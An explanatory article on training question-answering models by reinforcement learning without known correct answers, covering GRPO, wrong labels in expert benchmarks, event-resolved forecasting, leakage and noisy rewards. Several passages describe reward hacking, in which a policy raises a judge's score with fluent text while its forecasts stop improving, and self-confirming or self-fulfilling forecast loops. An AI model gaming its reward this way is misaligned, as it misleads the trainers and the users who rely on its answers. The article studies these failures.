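# Reinforcement learning for question answering when the correct answer is unknown

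## Training a question-answering model by reward: the set-up and the terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In question answering, the model's answers are scored, and the score, called the reward, should be high when an answer is correct. Scoring answers this way requires knowing the correct answer, which the trainer can look up for a sum in a school textbook but usually not for a medical prognosis or next year's house prices. The trainer then has to reward a substitute for correctness: a match with an answer key that may contain mistakes, the approval of a judge, agreement among the model's own answers, or a match with how events later turn out. Training on a substitute can still improve a model, but it can also make the model wrong more often and more persuasive when it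 is wrong.

### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains training by reward with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat earns a reward of +1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F, and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The rule it uses to choose an action from the observed temperature is called its policy. Each reward is easy to determine because it depends only on a thermometer reading.

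The policy is the question-answering model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to each question. The model draws each answer from that distribution, so it may answer the same question differently each time. A whole answer, including any written reasoning, counts as one action. Lambert notes that one question and one answer also make up a complete episode, because in the standard set-up the answer does not affect what the model faces next. The model has already learned from a large body of text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning shifts probabilities among answers that the model can already produce.

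In each round of training, the trainer picks a question, has the policy answer it several times, and obtains a reward for each answer. The trainer then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers with higher rewards more probable and those with lower rewards less probable.

Better-scored than what, though? A reward of 1 carries little information on a question that the model always gets right. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that is now in wide use, compares each answer with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

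Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, μ is the mean reward of the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far they spread around the mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its point of comparison from a second model that is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves the memory a second model would need.

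If three of eight answers to a question earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. With rewards of 0 and 1, and k rewarded answers in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, here √15/8, or about 0.484. Each rewarded answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each of the others has −0.375/0.484, about −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one of the eight answers earned the reward, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training reinforces a rewarded answer much more strongly when few others in the group are rewarded.

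If all eight answers earn the same reward, σ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update on a question is the contrast between the rewarded and the unrewarded answers, multiplied by σ. σ is largest when half the answers are rewarded.

GRPO computes advantages from whatever rewards it receives and, as Bay and Yearick put it, "does not decide truth by itself." Suppose that the three rewarded answers above were right and that the other five all gave the same wrong number. If the answer key contained that wrong number instead, five answers would earn 1, three would earn 0, and σ would stay at 0.484. The wrong answers would then have an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29, so the policy would take a step of the same length in the opposite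 direction.

Trainers often add a brake. The quantity they maximise is then

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved away from that of the starting model. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point; a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. The brake limits the damage that a bad reward can do. It limits the benefit of a good one in the same way, since it measures distance and takes no account of direction.

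### Where the reward comes from

Two basic methods supply the rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe hiring 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and then rank answers that models had produced. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. They then trained the policy to score highly on that prediction. The method suits matters such as tone and helpfulness, for which no answer key could exist. Its drawback for factual questions is that the target is, as Ouyang and colleagues write, the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", and people who cannot recognise the true answer can only prefer one that looks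 true. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

The other method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024). It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for any other. On school mathematics problems, for example, the checking function extracted the final number from the model's answer and compared it with the known correct answer. *Tulu 3* used a reward of 10. In what follows the reward is 1, and under GRPO this choice does not affect the advantages, because dividing by σ cancels the scale.

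The source of the rewards and the method for turning them into updates are separate choices, so changing the update method does not provide a correct answer where none is known. GRPO is now used mostly in RLVR, but *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model, sampling 64 answers to each question.

### True answer, label, opinion and reward

When training works as intended, the true answer, the label, the judge's opinion and the reward all agree. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Australia, the true answer is Canberra. The label is the answer that the training data treats as correct, but it may be wrong, because an annotator may have typed Sydney. A judge is a human or a model that scores an answer without having a label, and it may also accept Sydney if the sentence around it sounds assured. The reward is the number that enters the advantage formula. It comes from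 a judge or from a verifier, which is a program or model that compares the answer with the label. A verifier can also reject a correct answer. If the label is "Canberra", a verifier that matches text character by character will reject "Canberra, ACT".

A wrong answer that earns a reward is a false positive, and a correct answer that earns none is a false negative. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use these terms for verifier errors, but they apply equally well to errors caused by a judge or a faulty label. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, attribute reward errors in RLVR to either a wrong label or a faulty comparison. These two sources can be hard to tell apart. Some mathematics problems that they examined had several valid answers,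 but the answer key listed only one. A different valid answer was then marked incorrect, even though the listed answer was correct and a strict comparison with it would rightly find a mismatch.

Some accounts of RLVR do not consider whether the label is accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as "ground-truth verification" and gives the absence of reward-model error as its key advantage. The only failure it acknowledges is an incorrect answer that passes the check, such as a faulty program that passes a weak set of tests. This description is reasonable if the label is correct, but a deterministic comparison with a false label returns the same wrong reward every time, and it penalises correct answers as well as rewarding incorrect ones.

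A judge can score answers without a label, but judges tend to be overconfident, and their scores can depend on the order in which the answers appear. Answer checkers need a reference answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) states that no existing method offers a reward that is "both reference-free and trustworthy". A trainer without answers therefore has to distinguish between two rewards. The true reward is what the trainer wants, namely a correct answer. The proxy reward is the measurable score that stands in for it, and training acts only on the proxy.

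### Questions whose answer nobody has at hand

"Unknown" covers several situations, and the substitute for the missing answer depends on which one the trainer is in.

An expert could answer some questions, but getting expert answers for a whole training set would cost too much. For example, a biopsy would show whether a mole in a photograph is cancerous, but a hundred thousand biopsies would be too expensive just to train a model. The trainer instead uses cheaper labels from less qualified annotators, old records or another model, and accepts that some will be wrong.

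Other questions can only be answered later, such as whether a new café will still be open in a year. For these, the natural substitute for a known correct answer is the eventual outcome. The trainer stores the model's answer, waits, and assigns the reward once the outcome is known.

In a stranger case, the model may be able to answer a question that its trainer cannot. Suppose the trainer has a letter in Hungarian but does not read the language. A model trained on a lot of Hungarian text can probably translate it. The trainer cannot grade the translation, but can ask for it many times and treat the most common version as correct. A label that the model itself produces in this way is called a pseudo-label.

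Some questions cannot be settled by spending money or by waiting. For example, nobody can check whether a woman who turned down a job in another city would have been happier there, because that life never happened. For these questions the trainer has to rely on opinion, and asks a judge which answer seems more sensible.

These boundaries depend on the trainer's budget and on how long the trainer can wait. Hiring a translator turns the question about the Hungarian letter into an ordinary one with an expert answer, and a trainer who cannot wait a year to learn what happened to the café will ask a judge now. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey much the same substitutes: reference answers, learned judges, certainty or agreement within the model, and observable consequences in an environment. They warn that rewards based less on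 independent evidence are more prone to correlated errors and to exploitation by the policy.

### Four failures, and one drug trial

Each substitute tends to go wrong in its own way, and the question of whether a drug trial will succeed can illustrate them all. Suppose a company is testing a heart drug against a placebo, and the trial succeeds if the patients on the drug do measurably better.

A wrong label is an incorrect answer that the training data treats as correct. A verifier that works perfectly can still reward wrong answers if it compares them with a wrong label. For example, trials sometimes stop early because the drug works so well that withholding it from the placebo group would be unethical. If an annotator sees "terminated" in a registry and enters "failed", a policy that correctly answered yes earns a reward of 0, and training lowers the probability of a yes for similar drugs.

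A proxy objective is a measurable score that the trainer maximises in place of correctness. Training can then lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. For example, before the results of a drug trial are known, the trainer might ask a pharmacologist or a second language model to mark the policy's forecasts. The pharmacologist's marks carry information about the drug, so early training may well improve the forecasts. But a fluent page about receptors and earlier trials will probably get a higher mark than a bare "about even odds", and the policy can keep improving at writing such pages long after its forecasts have stopped improving.

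A self-confirming loop is training in which the model's confident mistakes earn reward and so become more confident. This can happen without a faulty annotator because the model's own most frequent answer serves as the label. Suppose that six of eight sampled answers say that the trial will succeed. "Yes" becomes the pseudo-label, the six answers have an advantage of about +0.58 and the other two −1.73, and the next sample of eight is more likely to contain seven "yes" answers. Once all eight agree, σ is zero and the question drops out of training. The policy is now nearly certain, although training has added no new information about the drug. If the drug does work, the same process has made the model more accurate, which is why trainers try it. Wrong labels from elsewhere can contribute to a similar process when they match errors the model was already prone to make. Zhu and Kang call this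 a confirmation bias loop.

A self-fulfilling answer is one that counts as correct partly because giving it changed the outcome. This can happen even when the label and verifier are both accurate. Suppose thousands of investors and patients consult the same model about a clinical trial, and it forecasts failure. The investors withdraw, too few patients enrol, the company abandons the trial, and the registry correctly shows no success. The policy receives a reward of 1, although a forecast of success might have kept the trial going and also received 1. The standard set-up cannot represent this effect because it treats the answer as the end of the episode.

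Careful scoring does not help by itself either. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report the probability they really believe. One such rule subtracts from 1 the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 70% and states p can expect a score of 1 − 0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p², which is highest at p = 0.7. This calculation treats the 0.7 as constant, but if the announcement affects the trial, the chance of success depends on p. A prediction that is still correct after its announcement is called a fixed point, and a question can have more than one. If a published forecast of 10% drives away enough investors to lower the chance to 10%, that forecast is a fixed point, and 70% may be another. Either forecast would be accurate once announced, but patients would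 have very different prospects under each.

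## Where the correct answers come from, and how often they are wrong

For hard questions, trainers mostly get their labels from answer keys that experts write or, for forecasts, from what later happens. Both sources produce some wrong labels, and audits since 2025 have found many more mistakes in expert answer keys than the original reviewers caught.

### Expert answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions and submitted each one with an answer and a written solution. A program then put each question to several leading language models, and only questions the models failed to answer correctly went on to human reviewers.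 The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about half of the answers and that about a fifth depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it would probably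 be a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

Phan and colleagues, who created the benchmark, then reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset and arrived at about 18%. Much of the gap comes from the rule for counting a question as faulty. They used several reviewers and let the question's writer reply to objections. When they counted every question to which a single expert objected, their figure rose to 25%. They estimate 15.4% for the whole public test, based on two audits of 300 questions each. They call these figures disagreement rates, which is more accurate than "error rates" because reviewers can be wrong too. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence needed to confirm the answer, such as a decades-old paper.

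Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), working at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, several models made eight attempts at each question, and in-house experts weighed the results. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams independently repaired the flawed questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts settled on a final version of 1,143 of them. That left 689 of the 2,500 questions uncertain.

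The figure of 1,143 overstates the number of wrong labels, since it apparently includes questions where only the written solution needed work. The models' scores allow a better estimate. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose by 38 points (from 14% to 52%) on questions whose wording or answer changed, and by 10 points (from 33% to 43%) on the whole test. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 10/38 of the test, or 26%, and most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share. Some of those changes are debatable. One question was how often a large model accepts text proposed by a draft model when the two are the same model. The original answer was a rate below 1, because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is the algorithm's rate if those differences are ignored.

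The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had a similar flaw, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to the 12 June changelog entry on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

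Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account of the update, reports that earlier human reviews had found that about one in 20 problems needed correction. It also reports Epoch's finding that all the models' scores rose while their ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if correct answers had been marked wrong in the old version.

Errors can also come from the grading program or the problem statement rather than the label. In January 2026, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found that its grading program had mishandled one of the hardest problems and that the statement of another was faulty. Epoch could regrade the existing answers to the first problem, but it had to run the models again on the corrected version of the second.

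Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are test sets, used to measure models after training, so these audits do not give an error rate for training data. A training set of school arithmetic probably has far fewer mistakes, because almost anyone can check it. A training set of graduate-level chemistry could easily have more, since trainers need many more questions than testers do and have less expert time to spend on each. The audits show that a large share of hard questions can have faulty wording or wrong answers even with qualified authors, prize money and a round of expert review.

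### Why hard questions collect wrong labels

Fewer people can check hard questions, and each check takes longer. The incentives can also work against accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question was accepted. To qualify, a question had to be one that the models got wrong, and an easy question meets that condition if its listed answer is wrong.

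Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a share w of all submitted labels is wrong, that the models answer a share a of the soundly labelled questions correctly, and that they match a wrong label with probability m. If the organisers keep only the questions on which the models' answer differs from the label, the share of wrong labels among the kept questions is

w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

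Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels, and the models match a wrong label 2% of the time. The filter removes questions where the models match the label, so it keeps 49 of the 50. If the models answer 60% of the other 950 correctly, the filter keeps 380 of those, and the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 49/429, or about 11%. If they answer 90% correctly, it keeps only 95, and the share is 49/144, or about 34%. At 99%, the share is about 84%. The share rises because the filter removes more correctly labeled questions as the models improve, even though the contributors made the same number of errors in each case.

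The result depends little on the 2% figure. If the models matched a wrong label 20% of the time, perhaps because they shared the contributor's misconception, the shares at 60% and 90% accuracy would still be about 10% and 30%.

The filter on Humanity's Last Exam was strict. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If each attempt had been a separate question, and only 3% had wrong answers but all of those passed the filter, about 16% of the questions sent to review would have had wrong answers. This simplifies the real process, in which contributors could alter a question and try again, and human reviewers removed some mistakes. Still, a small share of wrong answers among the submissions is enough to produce error rates like those in the audits.

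Trainers often apply a similar filter by dropping the questions that the policy always gets right, which removes soundly labelled questions and keeps wrongly labelled ones. GRPO does this automatically, since the policy learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer earns a reward of 1. As the policy improves, wrongly labelled questions make up a growing share of the unsolved ones. However, under GRPO a wrong label has no effect when no sampled answer matches it.

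### Labels supplied by events

Events can label questions that no expert can answer yet. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events. For each question they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and stated a probability p, and its reward was

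R = −(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the quadratic rule from the drug-trial example, lowered by 1. The squared gap is the Brier score, for which lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In a second experiment Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 questions that a program had generated.

The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The trained forecaster in the table is the average of seven runs of a model trained on the larger set of questions. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened.

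| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes helped the small model overtake o1, a much larger reasoning model from 2024, but both remained well behind the market's prices. In a simulation where each model placed a one-share bet on every test question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39.

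The usual form of GRPO did badly here. Without safeguards, it put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues blame the division by σ. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the policy gives two answers, 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.01 and 0. If it does not, they are −0.81 and −1. The answer 0.9 has the better average reward, −0.09 against −0.10. Without the division, the advantage of answering 1.0 is +0.005 when the event happens and −0.095 when it does not, which averages −0.005, so training discourages it. With the division, the two advantages become +1 and −1, which average 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training pushes the policy towards certainty. The scoring rule is still proper, but the division gives the rare large loss the same weight per occurrence as the common small gain.

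When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they added penalties for both. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from the reward and does not divide by σ. They used ReMax for the trained model in the table.

Even with a sound update rule, one outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If an event with a true chance of 70% happens, a forecast of 80% scores better than the correct forecast of 70%. On average, the correct forecast scores better by only 0.01 per question, while the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A trainer would need roughly 340 independent questions of this kind before the expected gain was twice its standard error. Questions are often not independent, however. In *Pitfalls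 in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that the result of the 2024 American presidential election influenced the answers to many questions about 2025. A model that had guessed the winner and treated the guess as certain could have ranked first without being the best forecaster.

Labels taken from events can also be wrong, because somebody has to read the news and decide what happened. Paleka and colleagues cite mistaken or disputed resolutions on Polymarket, and a 1–5% error rate for a search-based system that resolved automatically generated questions. Such errors change which forecast scores best. If a resolver records the opposite outcome 3% of the time, the best forecast for an event that is 99% certain is 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03, or about 96%. A forecast can also influence the event later used to label it.

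### Later information in past questions

Few trainers can wait for new outcomes in every round of training, so they use questions about the past and try to keep the model from knowing what happened next. This is called backtesting, and Paleka and colleagues found that these attempts often fail.

Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question is known to have an answer already, that answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered by this kind of deduction. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related weakness, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one set of such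 questions, even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy.

Search engines are another source of leaks. A search for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, restricted to dates before the announcement, returned a page dated January that mentioned the prize. The order of the results can also leak information, even if every page is dated correctly. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently in the results, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic.

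The outcome may also have been in the model's original training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses the example of American central-bank statements from 2021. A model trained on later commentary can recall that inflation rose, instead of inferring from a statement that it will. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that cleaning the dataset does not solve this problem, because the information is in the model's parameters. Developers' published training cutoff dates help only in part. Paleka and colleagues recommend a margin of a few months after the published date, and treat the model's release date as the safe limit.

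Leaks do more harm in training than in testing, where they inflate the score. In training, they reward the policy for finding and using leaked information, so it can get better at spotting misdated articles without getting better at forecasting. To guard against leaks in their test set, Turtel and colleagues excluded questions whose scheduled close was in the future and had another model flag headlines that contained later information. For the training questions, they describe only the date limit on the headlines.

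Training can also leak answers. A policy that has been trained on who won an election already has the answer when a later training question asks who will win the primaries. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order. When a model was trained on the same questions again, it had in effect already learned what happened later, and it overfitted badly. Paleka and colleagues accept that sorting by date prevents the policy from using later events to answer earlier questions, but object that it teaches forecasting only over short periods, because the policy has always learned what happened just before the event in question, and a forecaster looking three years ahead lacks that information.

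### The pull towards questions that are easy to check

Questions tend to have short, definite answers whether experts or events supply them. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam asked for answers that a program could grade and banned open-ended questions. On FrontierMath the model must submit code that returns the answer, often an integer. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online essay, argues that mathematics contests with integer answers usually call for rather different skills from other mathematics. A policy rewarded for its answers to such problems gets no direct reward for writing a sound proof.

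Forecasting questions are lopsided in other ways. According to Paleka and colleagues, Polymarket leans towards sport and cryptocurrency prices, while users of another site, Manifold, ask about their own lives, such as whether they will go to the gym today. In one snapshot of ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. Questions generated from news reports cover more ground but can be so specific that nobody would have thought to ask them beforehand. One was whether somebody would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

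A trainer can have thousands of accurate labels but none for the questions users most want answered. A policy that gets better at predicting conflict counts and basketball results may or may not give better career advice, and this has to be tested separately. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on current forecasting tests carries over to forecasting in general.

### Repairing the labels, and what it costs

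The most obvious way to catch wrong labels is to have a second expert answer each question. If two experts each get 5% of the labels wrong, independently, they will disagree on nearly 10% of the questions, and a third expert can settle those. This works well for questions that take a minute. On FrontierMath, where the hardest problems can take a researcher days, checking a label properly takes about as much work as solving the problem again. Experts' errors are also not always independent. FutureHouse traced one suspect pharmacy answer in Humanity's Last Exam to what may have been a misleading slide in an online presentation, and noted that automated research tools often repeat the same mistake.

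Reviewers can use the selection effect to find errors with less work, by checking only the questions where a model disagrees with the label. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong labels, a model that correctly answers 90% of the correctly labelled questions will disagree with the label on 144 questions, including 49 of the 50 with wrong labels. Experts then have to re-solve 144 problems rather than 1,000, though about two-thirds of those labels will turn out to be right. This probably helps to explain how Epoch's AI-assisted review found so many errors that earlier reviewers had missed.

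The audit misses wrong labels that the model agrees with, so it will miss more of them if the model shares the experts' misconceptions. If the model agreed with 20% of the 50 wrong labels, the audit would miss ten. A trainer who skips the human check and adopts the model's answer replaces an expert's label with a pseudo-label. Zhai and colleagues used the models' answers only as supporting evidence and left the final decision to experts.

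Trainers can also remove questions that nobody can settle. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only past forecasting questions for which every possible outcome could have been confirmed by the date of the test. This rule excludes the question about the Queen's hundredth birthday, but it leaves fewer questions in a field that is already short of them. Removing the 689 uncertain questions from Humanity's Last Exam would shrink the test by 28%, and some subjects would lose more than others. Among the questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues could usually decide whether a mathematics or biology answer was right, but they had to leave roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the engineering and humanities answers as uncertain. A trainer who kept only the settled questions would have more accurate labels, but the policy would get even less practice in the subjects where answers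 are hardest to check.

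## What wrong labels do to training

Some wrong labels will survive any practical audit, and published estimates of the harm they do range from almost none to severe. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur independently from one answer to the next, so a careless marker may reject a correct answer today and accept the same answer tomorrow. Systematic errors repeat, so an answer key that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia causes the same wrong rewards in every round of training.

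### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO. They describe the verifier by a single number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = 1 − FN − FP

The false-negative rate, FN, is the share of correct answers that earn no reward, and the false-positive rate, FP, is the share of wrong answers that earn one. J is therefore the chance that a correct answer earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong answer does. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that is more likely to reward a wrong answer than a correct one.

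Take a single question, and let p be the share of the policy's answers to it that are wrong. The mean reward is μ = (1 − p)(1 − FN) + p × FP. A correct answer has an average advantage of (1 − FN − μ)/σ and a wrong answer has (FP − μ)/σ. The difference between the two is J/σ. Rad and colleagues show that p then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because an update needs both correct and wrong answers to compare, and once because a probability close to 0 or 1 moves little when the parameters change.

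Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy gives some correct and some wrong answers, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers grows or shrinks. If J is above 0, the share shrinks towards zero. If J is below 0, it grows until nearly every answer is wrong. If J is exactly 0, the share drifts randomly because of sampling.

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.7. When half the policy's answers are wrong, the mean reward is 0.55 and its standard deviation σ is about 0.497. Correct answers then have an average advantage of +0.70 and wrong ones −0.70. A perfect verifier would give +1 and −1, so the policy improves at about 70% of the normal speed. By the same equation, the speed falls to 56% of normal when a tenth of the answers are wrong and to 23% when a hundredth are, because the verifier still rejects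 one correct answer in ten, which keeps σ large. The share of wrong answers, p, still falls towards zero, so Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its final outcome.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python programming problems. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, stood in for a perfect verifier. They then flipped the test results at random to produce chosen error rates, and trained the model five times at each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

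| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, and the collapse at J = −0.1 is more severe than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues think the limit on answer length may cause part of the collapse. As the model deteriorates, more of its answers may exceed the limit, and the software gives those answers a reward of 0 even if they were on the right track, which lowers J further.

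The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. After 1,410 steps, every noisy run was still behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell what accuracy the runs would have reached with more training.

The two runs at J = 0.3 also differed, with the verifier that rejected 70% of correct answers doing less harm than the one that accepted 70% of wrong answers. The equation can account for this through σ. On a question where 87% of answers are wrong, σ is about 0.19 with the strict verifier and 0.44 with the lenient one, so the policy should learn more than twice as fast from the strict one. In practice the advantage is probably smaller, because many groups of eight answers would contain no rewarded answers.

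The equation assumes that the trainer samples each group of answers from the current policy, takes small steps and applies no KL penalty. The policy must sometimes answer correctly, or there are no correct answers to reinforce. Labeling errors must also be independent, with the same false-negative rate for every correct answer and the same false-positive rate for every wrong one.

With a KL penalty, random errors lower the policy's final accuracy as well as slowing its learning. The policy stops improving when the reward's push away from the starting model balances the penalty's pull back towards it. A smaller J weakens the push, so the policy settles closer to the starting model.

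Other experiments with random errors had mixed results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when 30% were flipped. J was 0.4 in that case, and the theory predicts only slower learning, so the effect of errors also depends on some property of the model that J does not measure.

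*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) raises a different objection, that real verifiers' errors persist. A wrong entry in an answer key, for example, is wrong on every pass through the training questions. One of the reassuring studies instead drew new errors on each pass, so a question with a 15% chance of a flipped reward would get the right reward on about eight or nine passes out of ten.

### Labels that are always wrong

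In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues seemed to show that even persistent errors do little harm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on labels that were all supposed to be incorrect, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of the same model trained on correct labels. Rewards assigned at random raised its accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

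Zhu and Kang rechecked the incorrect labels, which were answers the model had produced that had been marked wrong. Of the 20 they examined, eight were right. Some were valid alternatives missing from the answer key, and the checking program had failed to recognise others because of their format. They then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using a program and a second model, and inspected samples by hand. They found no mistakes in the last sample of 100. These checks removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels and left 12,769 problems with labels that were actually wrong.

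The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on these than after training on correct labels. The gap was 10.0 points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 8.5 points on problems from AMC, the easier contest that leads to it.

Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier finding is invalid. But their results still support part of it, because the model trained entirely on wrong labels beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem. What it learned was probably superficial, since a model rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box, right or wrong, did as well or better. When the models had several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model, so it was solving a narrower range of problems than before training.

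Random rewards do not depend on the labels, so the gains from them need a separate explanation. Gupta and Joshi report that these gains were small or negative for the Llama and OLMo2 models, and largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the test problems were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training on random rewards activates memorised answers, and traces the effect to particular layers of the network.

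The dispute is still open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe to be uncontaminated, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's answers are, through clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. Whichever account is right, a higher score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards.

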